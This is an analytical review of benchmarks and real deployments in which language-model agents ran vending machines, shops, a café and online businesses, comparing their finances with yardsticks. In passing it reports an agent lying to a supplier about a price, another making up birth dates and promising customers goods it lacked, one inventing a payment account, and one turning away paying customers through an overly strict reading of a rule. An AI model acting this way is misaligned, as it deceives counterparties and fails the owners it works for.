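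The table shows each model's average over three runs. The assortment score measures how profitable the chosen mix of products should be, and the last column estimates the gross profit the agent lost by mispricing the stock it had.

| | Final assets (yuan) | Assortment score | Shelf space filled | Loss from pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 0.992 | 89% | 30.18 |
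| Stock-control rule | 210,970 | 1.034 | 65% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 0.817 | 61% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 0.622 | 82% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 0.500 | 32% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 0.661 | 42% | 3.29 |

All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, a much better record than in the supermarket or the software company. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the rule, and it did so in all three of its runs.

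### What the scores are compared with

A final balance means little without a yardstick, and the researchers chose very different ones.

| Simulation | Yardstick | Its result | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | One person's first attempt | $844 | $2,218 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Estimate for a strong human strategy | About $63,000 | $16,484 |
| *CEO-Bench* | Fixed rule, tuned in the simulator | $15.76 million | $12.63 million |
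| *CEO-Bench* | Estimated upper limit | About $2.2 billion | $12.63 million |
| AutoVend | Stock-control rule | 210,970 yuan | 309,350 yuan |
| RetailBench | Policy that can see hidden data | 131,510 | 24,351 |

The person in the first Vending-Bench had no experience of the task and played once, for five hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average result was far higher than this person's, but its worst was far lower. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task, but a single attempt can't confirm that. The $63,000 figure for the second version is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a measured result.

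Claude Fable 5's best run in *CEO-Bench* reached 80% of the fixed rule's result but less than 1% of the estimated upper limit. Neither comparison is quite fair to the model. The upper limit assumes that the company serves all 26 customer groups at the highest prices they will support, with some allowance for things going wrong. The rule keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts capacity to recent use. The researchers tried many settings of it in the simulator and kept the best, whereas the agents had to learn the market while spending money in it. The rule's result shows that a simple, steady policy can earn $15.76 million, but not that a newcomer could have identified that policy on the first day.

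The supermarket's yardstick has an even larger advantage because it uses data that the simulator hides from the agent. Even a perfectly rational agent would have to spend time and money learning which suppliers were good. So some of the gap of about 107,000 comes from the value of that information, and the rest comes from mistakes.

AutoVend has the fairest comparison of the five simulations because its rule uses only information the agents could also obtain. The rule applies the newsvendor formula to the last 30 days of sales, restocks weekly and tests small price changes. A shopkeeper could run it on a spreadsheet, so the four models' failure to match it is more significant than falling short of an ideal policy would be.

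### When language models play the suppliers

Simulated customers and suppliers can also distort a score. *CEO-Bench* criticises both versions of Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises that would be unrealistic in business. For example, an agent might get a lower price by promising huge future orders. To avoid this, CEO-Bench's own simulation of a software company uses explicit rules for almost every outcome.

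An episode from September 2026 supports part of the criticism. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. Andon Labs reports that the new supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might have believed the same lie, but could also have asked to see an invoice.

A model can score highly without such lies. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, and it earned about $6,000 more than Opus 5.5. The simulated suppliers may still have been too generous in other ways, so the dollar amounts are a poor forecast of what a model would earn from a real machine.

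A simulator with explicit rules still depends on assumptions. Shi and colleagues fitted demand to sales records from 99 real machines, and their simulator reproduced the total volume of later sales to within 0.7%. But they chose how sensitive customers are to price without checking it against data, and the figures for losses from pricing depend on that choice.

### Poor judgment or losing track?

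An agent can lose money because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it knows, or because it loses track of stock, orders and earlier decisions. The supermarket study comes closest to separating the two. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether an agent had looked up all the important information before each order or price change. GPT-5.5 had done so 97% of the time, but its prices were on average about 18% away from the estimated best price, and no other model came closer. GPT-5.5 had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, which is a failure of economic judgment.

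The agents' choice of suppliers shows the same pattern. Across all runs, they picked the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the highest-quality one 21.5% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from choosing among five at random. Poor quality leads to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later sales. The agents checked these signs of poor quality less consistently than they checked prices, so part of the problem was that they lacked evidence about quality.

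The agents also lost track of most of their products. More than 30 products could sell on a single day, but the agents looked up or changed between one and eight a day on average. Even the most attentive model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, missed a third of the products that were selling fastest or had run out. Within a week, it returned to 73% of the products it had acted on, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still ended with more than twice DeepSeek's net worth, perhaps because its prices were better. This hints that judgment can make up for weaker follow-up, but each model was run only once, and the researchers warn that their measures don't establish causes.

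In AutoVend, good pricing couldn't make up for empty shelves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost the least from pricing and wasted the least stock, but its machines were completely empty a quarter of the time, often while suitable products sat in the warehouse. GPT-6.1 Sol, the winner, kept its machines full of products that people wanted but priced them badly, losing an estimated 30 yuan per machine per day, or about 109,000 yuan over the run.

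Some individual mistakes are easy to classify. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the previous day's visit, and added four items to it. This was poor judgment, because its instructions stated the fee and the sales were on record. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when the warehouse already held 2,158 and none had sold for weeks. It had placed the same order for 21 products six times, so it was probably repeating an old list without checking the stock.

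Losing track over time may not be the models' only problem. *CEO-Bench* also ran the simulation for 50 days instead of 500, and every model tested still finished with less money than it had started with. This isn't proof of poor judgment, because a new software company may lose money in its first 50 days even under good management. The full simulation measured judgment more directly. Each customer group responded best to one of several advertising channels, and random spending would have put 20% of the budget into the right one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put in a larger share than that, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash put in a smaller one. The two Claude models also made much smaller errors when forecasting their cash four weeks ahead.

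More experience didn't reliably help. In 13 of the 15 AutoVend runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although changes in weather and holidays may have contributed. One of GLM-5.3-Flash's runs shows how an agent can fix a mistake without learning from it. On day 163, the agent tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units in total. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four requests and fixed them the same way.

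## How have models done with real money and real customers?

Language models have lost money in most of the real businesses researchers have let them run. The main exception is Anthropic's office shop, which lost money at first but rarely had a loss-making week by December 2025. A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both open since April 2026, had not made a profit as of the latest reports. All 15 online businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money over their 77 hours.

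| | Model | Starting money | Period | Human help | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | Spring 2025 | Restocking; Andon Labs acted as wholesaler | Loss |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | – | Until December 2025 | Restocking, approving purchases, rescuing the agent from bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
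| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Since April 2026 | Shop staff; Andon Labs employs them and reviewed a dismissal | No profit by August 2026 |
| Stockholm café | Google Gemini | About $21,000 | Since April 2026 | Baristas | No profit by November 2026 |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | $1,000 per business | 77 hours from November 30, 2026 | Some tasks that the agents passed to a person | All 15 businesses lost money |

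Every agent had profit as a goal, so these deployments test how well agents reach a goal. Andon Labs ran or helped run all of them, so one company's choices of location, rules and tools affect most of the evidence.

### An office shop that stopped losing money

In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent Claudius sold snacks and special orders from a small fridge and some baskets, and customers checked out on an iPad. According to Anthropic, Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose e-mail tool couldn't reach the outside world. The customers were real, but the agent never had to negotiate with an independent supplier.

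Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one.

Claudius was much worse at pricing. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up an $85 profit. It raised a price because of high demand only once, adding 45 cents to a citrus fruit. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

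Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. This amounted to a general price cut, and any item with a profit margin below 25% would sell at a loss when discounted. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to be sold at a loss, because it had quoted prices without looking up the cost.

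Some of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with economic judgment. For a while, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. On April 1, 2025, it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In phase two, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools. The stock list always showed what each item had cost, and a customer database kept track of orders. Claudius could compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve each purchase.

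According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco, but still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

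Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund loses as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so the refunds and credits may have cancelled out the savings. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite Cash's management.

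The improvement was real, but its cause is unclear because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same few months, and employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. To measure what the newer model contributed, Anthropic could run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools.

Claudius also remained easy to exploit. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the difference, and if it fell below, the customer would. At a market price of $1.00 a pound, the shop would have owed $140. It planned to charge nothing for taking this risk. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

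Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test Claudius in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Adding rent and wages

Andon Market, a store run by an AI agent, has far higher costs than a fridge in an office. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, hired staff and chose a stock of books, candles, prints and games.

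By August 2026 the store had made sales but no profit. When a reporter from the local news site SFGATE visited in September, there were no customers, as Slashdot relayed. One quiet visit says little about average sales, but a shop with a lease needs steady custom. Suppose rent and wages come to $15,000 a month, and half of each sale is left after paying for the goods. The shop then has to sell

$15,000 / 0.5 = $30,000

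of goods a month to break even, or about $1,000 a day. If the average customer spends $25, that means 40 paying customers every day. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why good pricing alone may not save a shop in the wrong place. Andon Labs committed to the lease before Luna made its first decision.

Luna also had trouble managing people. It wrote an attendance policy but lost track of it, and one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. The immediate problem was memory, since Luna could apply the policy once it had found it.

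In Stockholm, Mona set up the café's electricity and internet, placed job advertisements, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the food and drinks. Landymore reported in May that the café had taken in $5,700 since mid-April and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000. The café was between about $10,000 and $16,000 behind after less than a month, depending on whether the $16,000 already accounts for income from sales.

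Setup costs explain some of this, and Andon Labs hoped they explained most of it. A café pays once for a permit or an electricity contract and benefits for years. Other spending was wasteful. Besides the rubber gloves, Mona bought 6,000 napkins, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

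Besides its setup costs, the café also had low sales, which have probably fallen since it opened. It took in at least $190 a day on average in the first month, but Tuutti reported in November that it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. Matching that average would require each customer to spend more than $19, which is a lot for coffee and a sandwich. Sales this low would be unlikely to cover a barista's wages even if Mona stopped wasting money.

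### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench used online businesses, which needed no rent or shop staff. Each of the three models ran five businesses and had to build the websites and find the customers. The models could take card payments and create other agents to help. Faisal lists the main rules: no unsolicited messages to potential customers, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that people couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

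The table uses the results that Andon Labs published for each business, ordered by the size of the loss.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | Exhibit Volume: $18 | Tacky & Bright: $95 | Pine & Crew: $130 |
| Second | Shack Atlas: $30 | Translated by Tomorrow: $104 (1 sale) | ClearLoad: $265 (1 sale) |
| Third | Nolan Drawing Office: $64 | Rescheck Desk: $134 (4 sales) | Hearthwish: $273 |
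| Fourth | Jolly Take: $81 | Santa Picked Up: $177 (4 sales) | Giltpost: $303 |
| Largest loss | Gathered Portrait: $254 | Same Day Funeral Programs: $503 (2 sales) | DayRun Print: $311 |
| Average loss | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Total revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |

Astra came first without selling anything, because the ranking counts only profit. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

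Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. Most of its revenue came from printed funeral programmes ($338) and energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316). It refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form.

Neon needed the least help and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. But it was less scrupulous, twice making up a birth date and promising customers things it didn't yet have. The rules allowed no human help, but Faisal reports that Astra filed 21 requests for it, so the three models may have received different amounts.

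### What a click has to earn

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, which charges a business when someone clicks on its advertisement. The most a business can pay per click without losing money is

share of clicks that become sales × average sale,

minus the cost of producing the order. Fable's 11 sales averaged about $63.45, and 1.7% of its clicks led to a purchase. Each click therefore brought in 0.017 × $63.45, or about $1.08. Faisal gives about 4% as a typical rate for businesses run by people. At that rate, the same click would have brought in $2.54. This is close to the $2.45 in revenue per visit from paid Google Search that von Hoffman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*, although businesses with other products and prices could arrive at that figure in a different way.

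The published results also allow an estimate of what Fable paid per click. Its five businesses lost $1,013 and took in $698, so they spent about $1,711. If 1.7% of clicks led to a sale, its 11 sales took about 650 clicks. If all the money had gone on advertising, each click would have cost $2.64. The actual cost was probably lower, because Fable must have spent some of the money on other things.

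If 4% of visitors had bought something, Fable would have made about 26 sales and taken in about $1,640 with the same spending. Its total loss would have fallen from $1,013 to about $70, not counting the cost of producing the extra orders. Most of the loss therefore came from visitors who clicked but didn't buy. Fable may have advertised to the wrong people, built unconvincing websites or sold things that few people wanted, but the totals don't show which.

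The average also hides large differences between Fable's products. Its five sales other than permit reports and funeral programmes brought in about $44 in total, or about $9 each.

| Product | Average sale | Revenue per click at 1.7% | Revenue per click at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral programmes | $169 | $2.87 | $6.76 |
| Permit reports | $79 | $1.34 | $3.16 |
| Other orders | $9 | $0.15 | $0.35 |
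| All 11 sales | $63 | $1.08 | $2.54 |

The 1.7% is an average across all five businesses, so the figures for individual products may be quite different. Still, a $9 sale can hardly cover the cost of search advertising. Even if a typical share of visitors bought the product, clicks would have to cost less than 35 cents. Fable could have done this calculation before buying any advertising, because it requires only a price and a rough guess at the share of visitors who buy.

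The more expensive products came closer to breaking even. Rescheck Desk spent about $450 and needed six sales at $79 to cover it, but made four. Same Day Funeral Programs spent about $841 and needed five sales at $169, but made two. It had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses and the largest loss.

### Was it wise to spend so little?

Andon Labs said that Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Judged by the final ranking, the calculation was correct, because a business that spent nothing would have finished at $0, ahead of all 15.

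But Astra didn't do nothing, because its five businesses lost $447 between them. If it was sure that none of them could make money, most of that spending was pointless. If it wanted to find out whether they could, it spent too little. At $2.64 a click, $65 buys about 25 clicks. Suppose a business is good enough to sell to 4% of its visitors. The chance that it makes no sale in 25 clicks is

0.96^25 ≈ 0.36,

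so more than a third of good businesses would fail this test. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one sale, Astra would have needed 74 clicks, or about $195 of the $1,000 it had for each business. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra's conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, and this arithmetic supports that view.

Whether a larger test would have been worth the money depends on how long the business can use the result. Suppose a $200 test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a business that earns $50 a day. On average the test adds $10 a day, so it pays for itself after 20 days. It would return about $3,650 over a year but only about $32 over 77 hours, so an agent maximizing only its final score should not pay for it.

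Spending little was therefore defensible under the benchmark's rules, even if Astra chose to do so without much evidence. If the owner wanted a business that lasted, it would have been a failure to explore. Turning away paying customers is harder to defend under either goal. One was a Santa actor who was available within the 24 hours, so accepting the order would apparently not have broken the delivery rule.

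Neon's results show that an agent can spend more without exploring well. Its businesses spent about $1,410 and made one sale. An agent testing ideas should move money away from the ones that fail, but four of Neon's five businesses lost similar amounts, between $265 and $311. An agent that spent about the same on each idea regardless of the response would produce the same pattern. A daily record of Neon's spending would show whether it did this.

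### How much do the losses prove?

These agents lost money with the tools and time they had. The losses are some evidence that the models choose badly, but they don't prove it, because a sensible manager can also lose money in a new business.

Seventy-seven hours is a very short time for a company that starts without a product or a customer. An online shop pays for its website and first advertisements immediately, while repeat customers and recommendations come later, if at all. The late-November launch also made Christmas products such as Santa Picked Up more attractive than in most months.

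Small samples make the order of the models uncertain too. Without Same Day Funeral Programs, Fable's average loss would have been about $128 instead of $203. Luck could also have changed which businesses made a profit. If Rescheck Desk's advertising brings in four sales on average, and customers arrive independently, a repeat of the experiment would bring in six or more about one time in five. With six sales, Rescheck Desk would have made a small profit in three days, before any extra production costs.

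The office shops had unusual customers. Andon Labs wrote in its 2025 safety report that people usually tried to trick its agents several times a day at every deployment. Few corner shops face that, so the losses overstate what the same agent would lose to ordinary customers. But the employees were also easier to sell to, because they already worked in the building, had a channel for sending requests and were curious about the shop. A vending machine in a railway station would face fewer tricks, but it also wouldn't get requests for items such as tungsten cubes.

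Publicity distorts the results of both the shop and the café. Some people probably visit because an AI is in charge, which raises sales above what the coffee or candles alone would bring in. Andon Labs also gains attention and research material that don't appear in the accounts, so the café may still be a good investment for the company despite its continuing losses. An ordinary owner might have closed the café months ago, so its survival doesn't show that it is close to making a profit.

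The results look better than they are because they leave out computing costs. Andon Labs didn't publish these costs for Make Me a Million-Bench, but a similar experiment gives a rough estimate. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents ran for 72 hours, earned nothing, and used about $2,800 in model fees, or $400 each, compared with $360 in real-world spending. At the same rate, fees for the 15 businesses would have been about $6,000, over twice their reported losses of $2,742. The rate could differ a lot between models and programs, but fees on that scale would matter more to an owner than Fable's advertising mistakes.

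### Evidence that the agents are improving

Project Vend is the best evidence of progress, because one shop with much the same customers went from losing money to mostly avoiding losses within a year. By the end, Claudius could reliably find a product, set a profitable price and complete the sale if the customer was acting in good faith. Clothius, an agent that Anthropic added to design custom clothing and gifts, made a decent profit on many of its products. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and no longer had to pay someone else to do the lettering.

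The 2026 agents also did work that Claudius never had to attempt. Mona dealt with permits and wholesalers, and Luna turned an empty shop into a store with staff and a brand. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the agents started without a business idea and received 12 orders in 77 hours through ordinary advertising. A few months earlier, in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, GPT-5.6 Sol was given a working phone app to promote and brought in no new revenue in 24 hours. The comparison is loose because the rules and durations differed, but it suggests improvement.

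Newer models have not produced steadily better financial results, because the tasks also became harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly avoided losses in an office, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 made no profit in a rented shop. This difference doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 was the worse manager. A fair test of progress would have both models run the same shop.

Finding customers may be the hardest of the new tasks. GPT-6 Astra finished a year of Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 with more than $15,000, but its successor GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in the real online market. In the simulation, people already walk past the vending machine, and the agent has to offer them suitable goods at suitable prices. An agent with a new website must first pay to find out whether anyone wants what it sells. The two tests differ in length and many other ways, but Fable's results also suggest that attracting buyers was the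 main difficulty.

Andon Labs concluded from Make Me a Million-Bench that the leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The advertising figures give this some support. Fable's businesses would nearly have broken even with a typical share of buyers, and two of them needed only two or three more sales each. But these figures exclude computing costs, and Fable would have had to more than double its share of buyers to break even.

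### No human managers to compare with

None of these deployments gave a person the same job, so nobody knows how much money a human manager would have made with Luna's lease and $100,000. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have dismissed the late employee much sooner, which is plausible but is a guess about one decision.

The closest thing to a human comparison in Make Me a Million-Bench is the figure that 4% of visitors buy. The comparison isn't fair, because that figure presumably includes established businesses that have had months or years to improve their websites and advertisements. A person might also sell to only 1.7% of visitors two days after building a website.

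A proper human control group would be fairly cheap for the online businesses. Andon Labs could give 15 people $1,000 each, the same rules and the same 77 hours, and pay them for their time. If these people lost about $200 each, Fable's result would be an ordinary outcome for a difficult task. If most of them made a profit, the models' losses would be much stronger evidence that the models lack business judgment.

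The shop and the café are harder to copy, because a second shop on another street would have different customers. Andon Labs could instead alternate managers in the same place, with an agent in charge one month and a person the next. Both would pay the same rent, but each would inherit the other's stock and reputation, so the experiment would need many months.

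## Do models act on the economic policy they state?

Models do not reliably act on the economic policy they state. In a supply-chain simulation from July 2026, four language models detected 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but two of them had higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that didn't take any warning signs into account. Models do better when the choice is yes or no. In a 2025 experiment with paid coding contracts, their decisions were mostly consistent with the chances of success they stated, although those estimates were too high.

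A model shows a knowing-doing gap when it states the correct belief or policy but fails to act on it. Tests of this gap examine the step between handling evidence correctly and reaching the goal, which are two parts of economic rationality.

### What a loss leaves open

Suppose a shop normally sells 20 units of a product a week, and demand rises to 30. Its agent orders 20, so the shop misses 10 sales. The agent may have believed that demand was still 20, or it may have written "demand is now about 30" and ordered 20 anyway. The accounts are the same either way, but better sales data would help only an agent that had misread demand.

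An agent may do worse than a comparison policy because that policy has more information, as it did in the supermarket simulation, so a worse result doesn't by itself show that the agent failed to act on what it knew. Behavior in real shops is even harder to interpret. Claudius announced an end to its discount codes and was offering them again within days. This looks like a knowing-doing gap, but an agent that had forgotten its announcement would behave the same way.

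Researchers therefore need to record what the agent believed when it acted and estimate how well it could have done with the same information.

### Right values, wrong button

The early evidence comes from bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and learns about an option only by trying it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model from 2024, on such a task. The model played 64 games and made 50 choices among several coloured buttons in each.

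The researchers told the model to follow a standard algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. The algorithm gives each button the value

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the player learns more about the button. For a button that the player has never pressed, the bonus is infinite, so the algorithm tries everything once before it repeats anything.

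In one sample answer, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It wrote down the algorithm and gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47, and every untried button an infinite value. It then pressed green instead of an untried button, writing that green's value was "high enough to warrant another try". The values for blue and green were slightly off, but this didn't change the correct choice, because the untried buttons still had higher values.

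Schmied and colleagues counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the correct button, which happened in 87% of decisions. When the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only about 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it pressed the highest-valued button among those it had already tried.

Once a player has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best button overall, and the study counts pressing it as correct. All of the presses in the 64% must therefore have come while at least one button was untried. The gap in this experiment arose mostly because the model tended not to try new buttons. When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the model's results came close to the algorithm's.

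This reluctance didn't always lead to worse results. The algorithm did better than the models with 10 buttons. With 20 buttons, however, Gemma 2 27B and the smaller Gemma 2 9B had lost less than the algorithm after 50 presses, probably because the algorithm spent its first 20 presses trying every button. The experiment shows that the model didn't follow the policy it had written down, but following it wouldn't always have improved its results.

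The 2026 version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* reports that the model behaved much as before even when the researchers told it outright that buttons with infinite values are always better.

The study also trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning and choices that earned rewards. In games with 10 buttons, training raised the share of buttons the 2B model tried by about 12 percentage points, and the model lost less. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from 50% to 70%. But the 87%, 64% and 24% figures come from the 27B model, because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the values. The study therefore shows that training increased exploration, but it doesn't show that the trained models followed their own stated values more often.

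### Six hidden problems and one weekly order

A bandit task has a known correct answer at every step, but business decisions rarely have one. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is closer to running a company but still separates misreading the situation from acting badly. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks and tries to minimize total cost. Each week it reads a dashboard, places one order and must write a rationale before the simulation continues, so every run produces 26 statements of what the agent believed.

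The agent cannot directly see six conditions that change: demand, the reliability of its cheapest supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. It sees only symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth, and some of these are misleading. The scorecard overstates the supplier's reliability, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure.

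The prices make it hard to decide how much to spend on protection against trouble. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the next week and carries at most 20 units a week. Every missed sale costs $20, and every unit in the warehouse or on its way costs $1 a week. An agent that recognises trouble early can protect itself cheaply, but one that buys too much protection can spend more than the trouble would have cost.

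Deb and Krishnan generated the random events in advance, and the agent's actions cannot change them. Every model and the two policies used for comparison therefore face the same port delays and demand surges.

The lower yardstick is a simple rule that reads none of the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on the way up to

20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units.

Demand normally averages 20 units a week with a standard deviation of 4. The rule covers four weeks of demand, three for shipping and one until the next order. The 1.67 adds a safety margin based on the newsvendor formula. Being one unit short costs $20 and having one unit too many costs $1, so the stock should cover demand with a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

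The upper yardstick, which Deb and Krishnan call a fair oracle, uses the same dashboard as the agent and has no access to the hidden conditions. It updates the probability of each condition with Bayes' rule, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short menu. For example, when the canal is in its warning state, it has a 50% chance of closing the next week and a 20% chance of producing a false alarm. If traffic then collapses, the oracle calculates the probability of a real closure as 0.50/(0.50 + 0.20), or about 71%.

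A model's skill score shows where its cost falls between the two yardsticks. In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 on average and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet's skill score was therefore

(9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932) = 562/2,169 ≈ 0.26.

It captured about a quarter of the value of reading the dashboard well. A model with a negative score would have saved money by ignoring the dashboard and using the simple rule.

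Each of the four models ran the same 50 scenarios once. A smaller model read the rationales and recorded which problems they named.

| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Median skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 |
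| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 |

The models detected problems about equally well, so detection can't explain why their costs differed so much. The two models with the lowest mean scores detected problems slightly faster. DeepSeek beat the simple rule in more than half of the scenarios, but a minority of very expensive runs brought its mean score below zero.

### Ordering too little and paying too much

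The scenario in the worked example also shows an agent reacting too little. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. Sonnet noticed the growing delays in week 16 and skipped its next sea order, planning to reassess once conditions improved. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing. It wrote that the 104 units on their way were "roughly 4–5 weeks of cover", although the same rationale mentioned a 15-day wait at the port.

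That estimate was too generous. Demand averaged about 30 units a week, so 104 units would have lasted three and a half weeks, and they couldn't serve any customers while the port held them up. The importer ended four weeks in a row with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. That roughly matches the prices, at which 30 missed sales cost $600 and 104 units in transit cost another $104. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the congestion cleared. Sonnet still beat the simple rule in this scenario, so a serious mistake doesn't always produce a negative score.

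DeepSeek overreacted to a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It recognised the closure at once, locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, on top of 117 already on their way. The combined 197 units equalled almost ten weeks of normal demand and would have cost nearly $200 a week to hold, about twice as much as the simple rule's target stock. In week 6 DeepSeek correctly wrote that the canal was reopening, but it had already committed the money. Its skill score for the run was −1.45.

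Sonnet overpaid for protection in other scenarios. It did worse than the simple rule in nine of them, and in each of the nine it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it fell behind. About nine in ten of those air shipments came during a real disruption, so Sonnet was mostly responding to actual problems.

GPT-5.4 seems to have erred in the other direction. It never paid for a quality inspection in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, even though its rationales named those problems, and Deb and Krishnan count this as underuse. The published prices suggest that GPT-5.4 was usually right. At the worst quality level, 6% of units are defective, so a delivery of 20 units contains 1.2 defective ones on average. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of them, or 0.84 units. Each recovered unit saves $15 in repairs and at most a $20 missed sale, so the inspection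 saves no more than

0.84 × ($15 + $20) ≈ $29.

An inspection pays for itself only on larger deliveries, so naming a problem and doing nothing about it can be good economics.

In 87% of the scenarios with a price spike, GPT-5.4 also never fixed its freight rate. This is harder to defend because fixing the rate is free, although fixing it after prices have risen only locks in the high price.

### How much of the shortfall is a failure to act?

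Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly at acting on problems rather than at recognizing them. In scenarios with long port congestion, models still ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a current problem.

That figure is weak evidence on its own, because models are more likely to notice severe problems, which are also more likely to cause stockouts. Across all scenarios, every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it named a problem than in weeks when it missed one.

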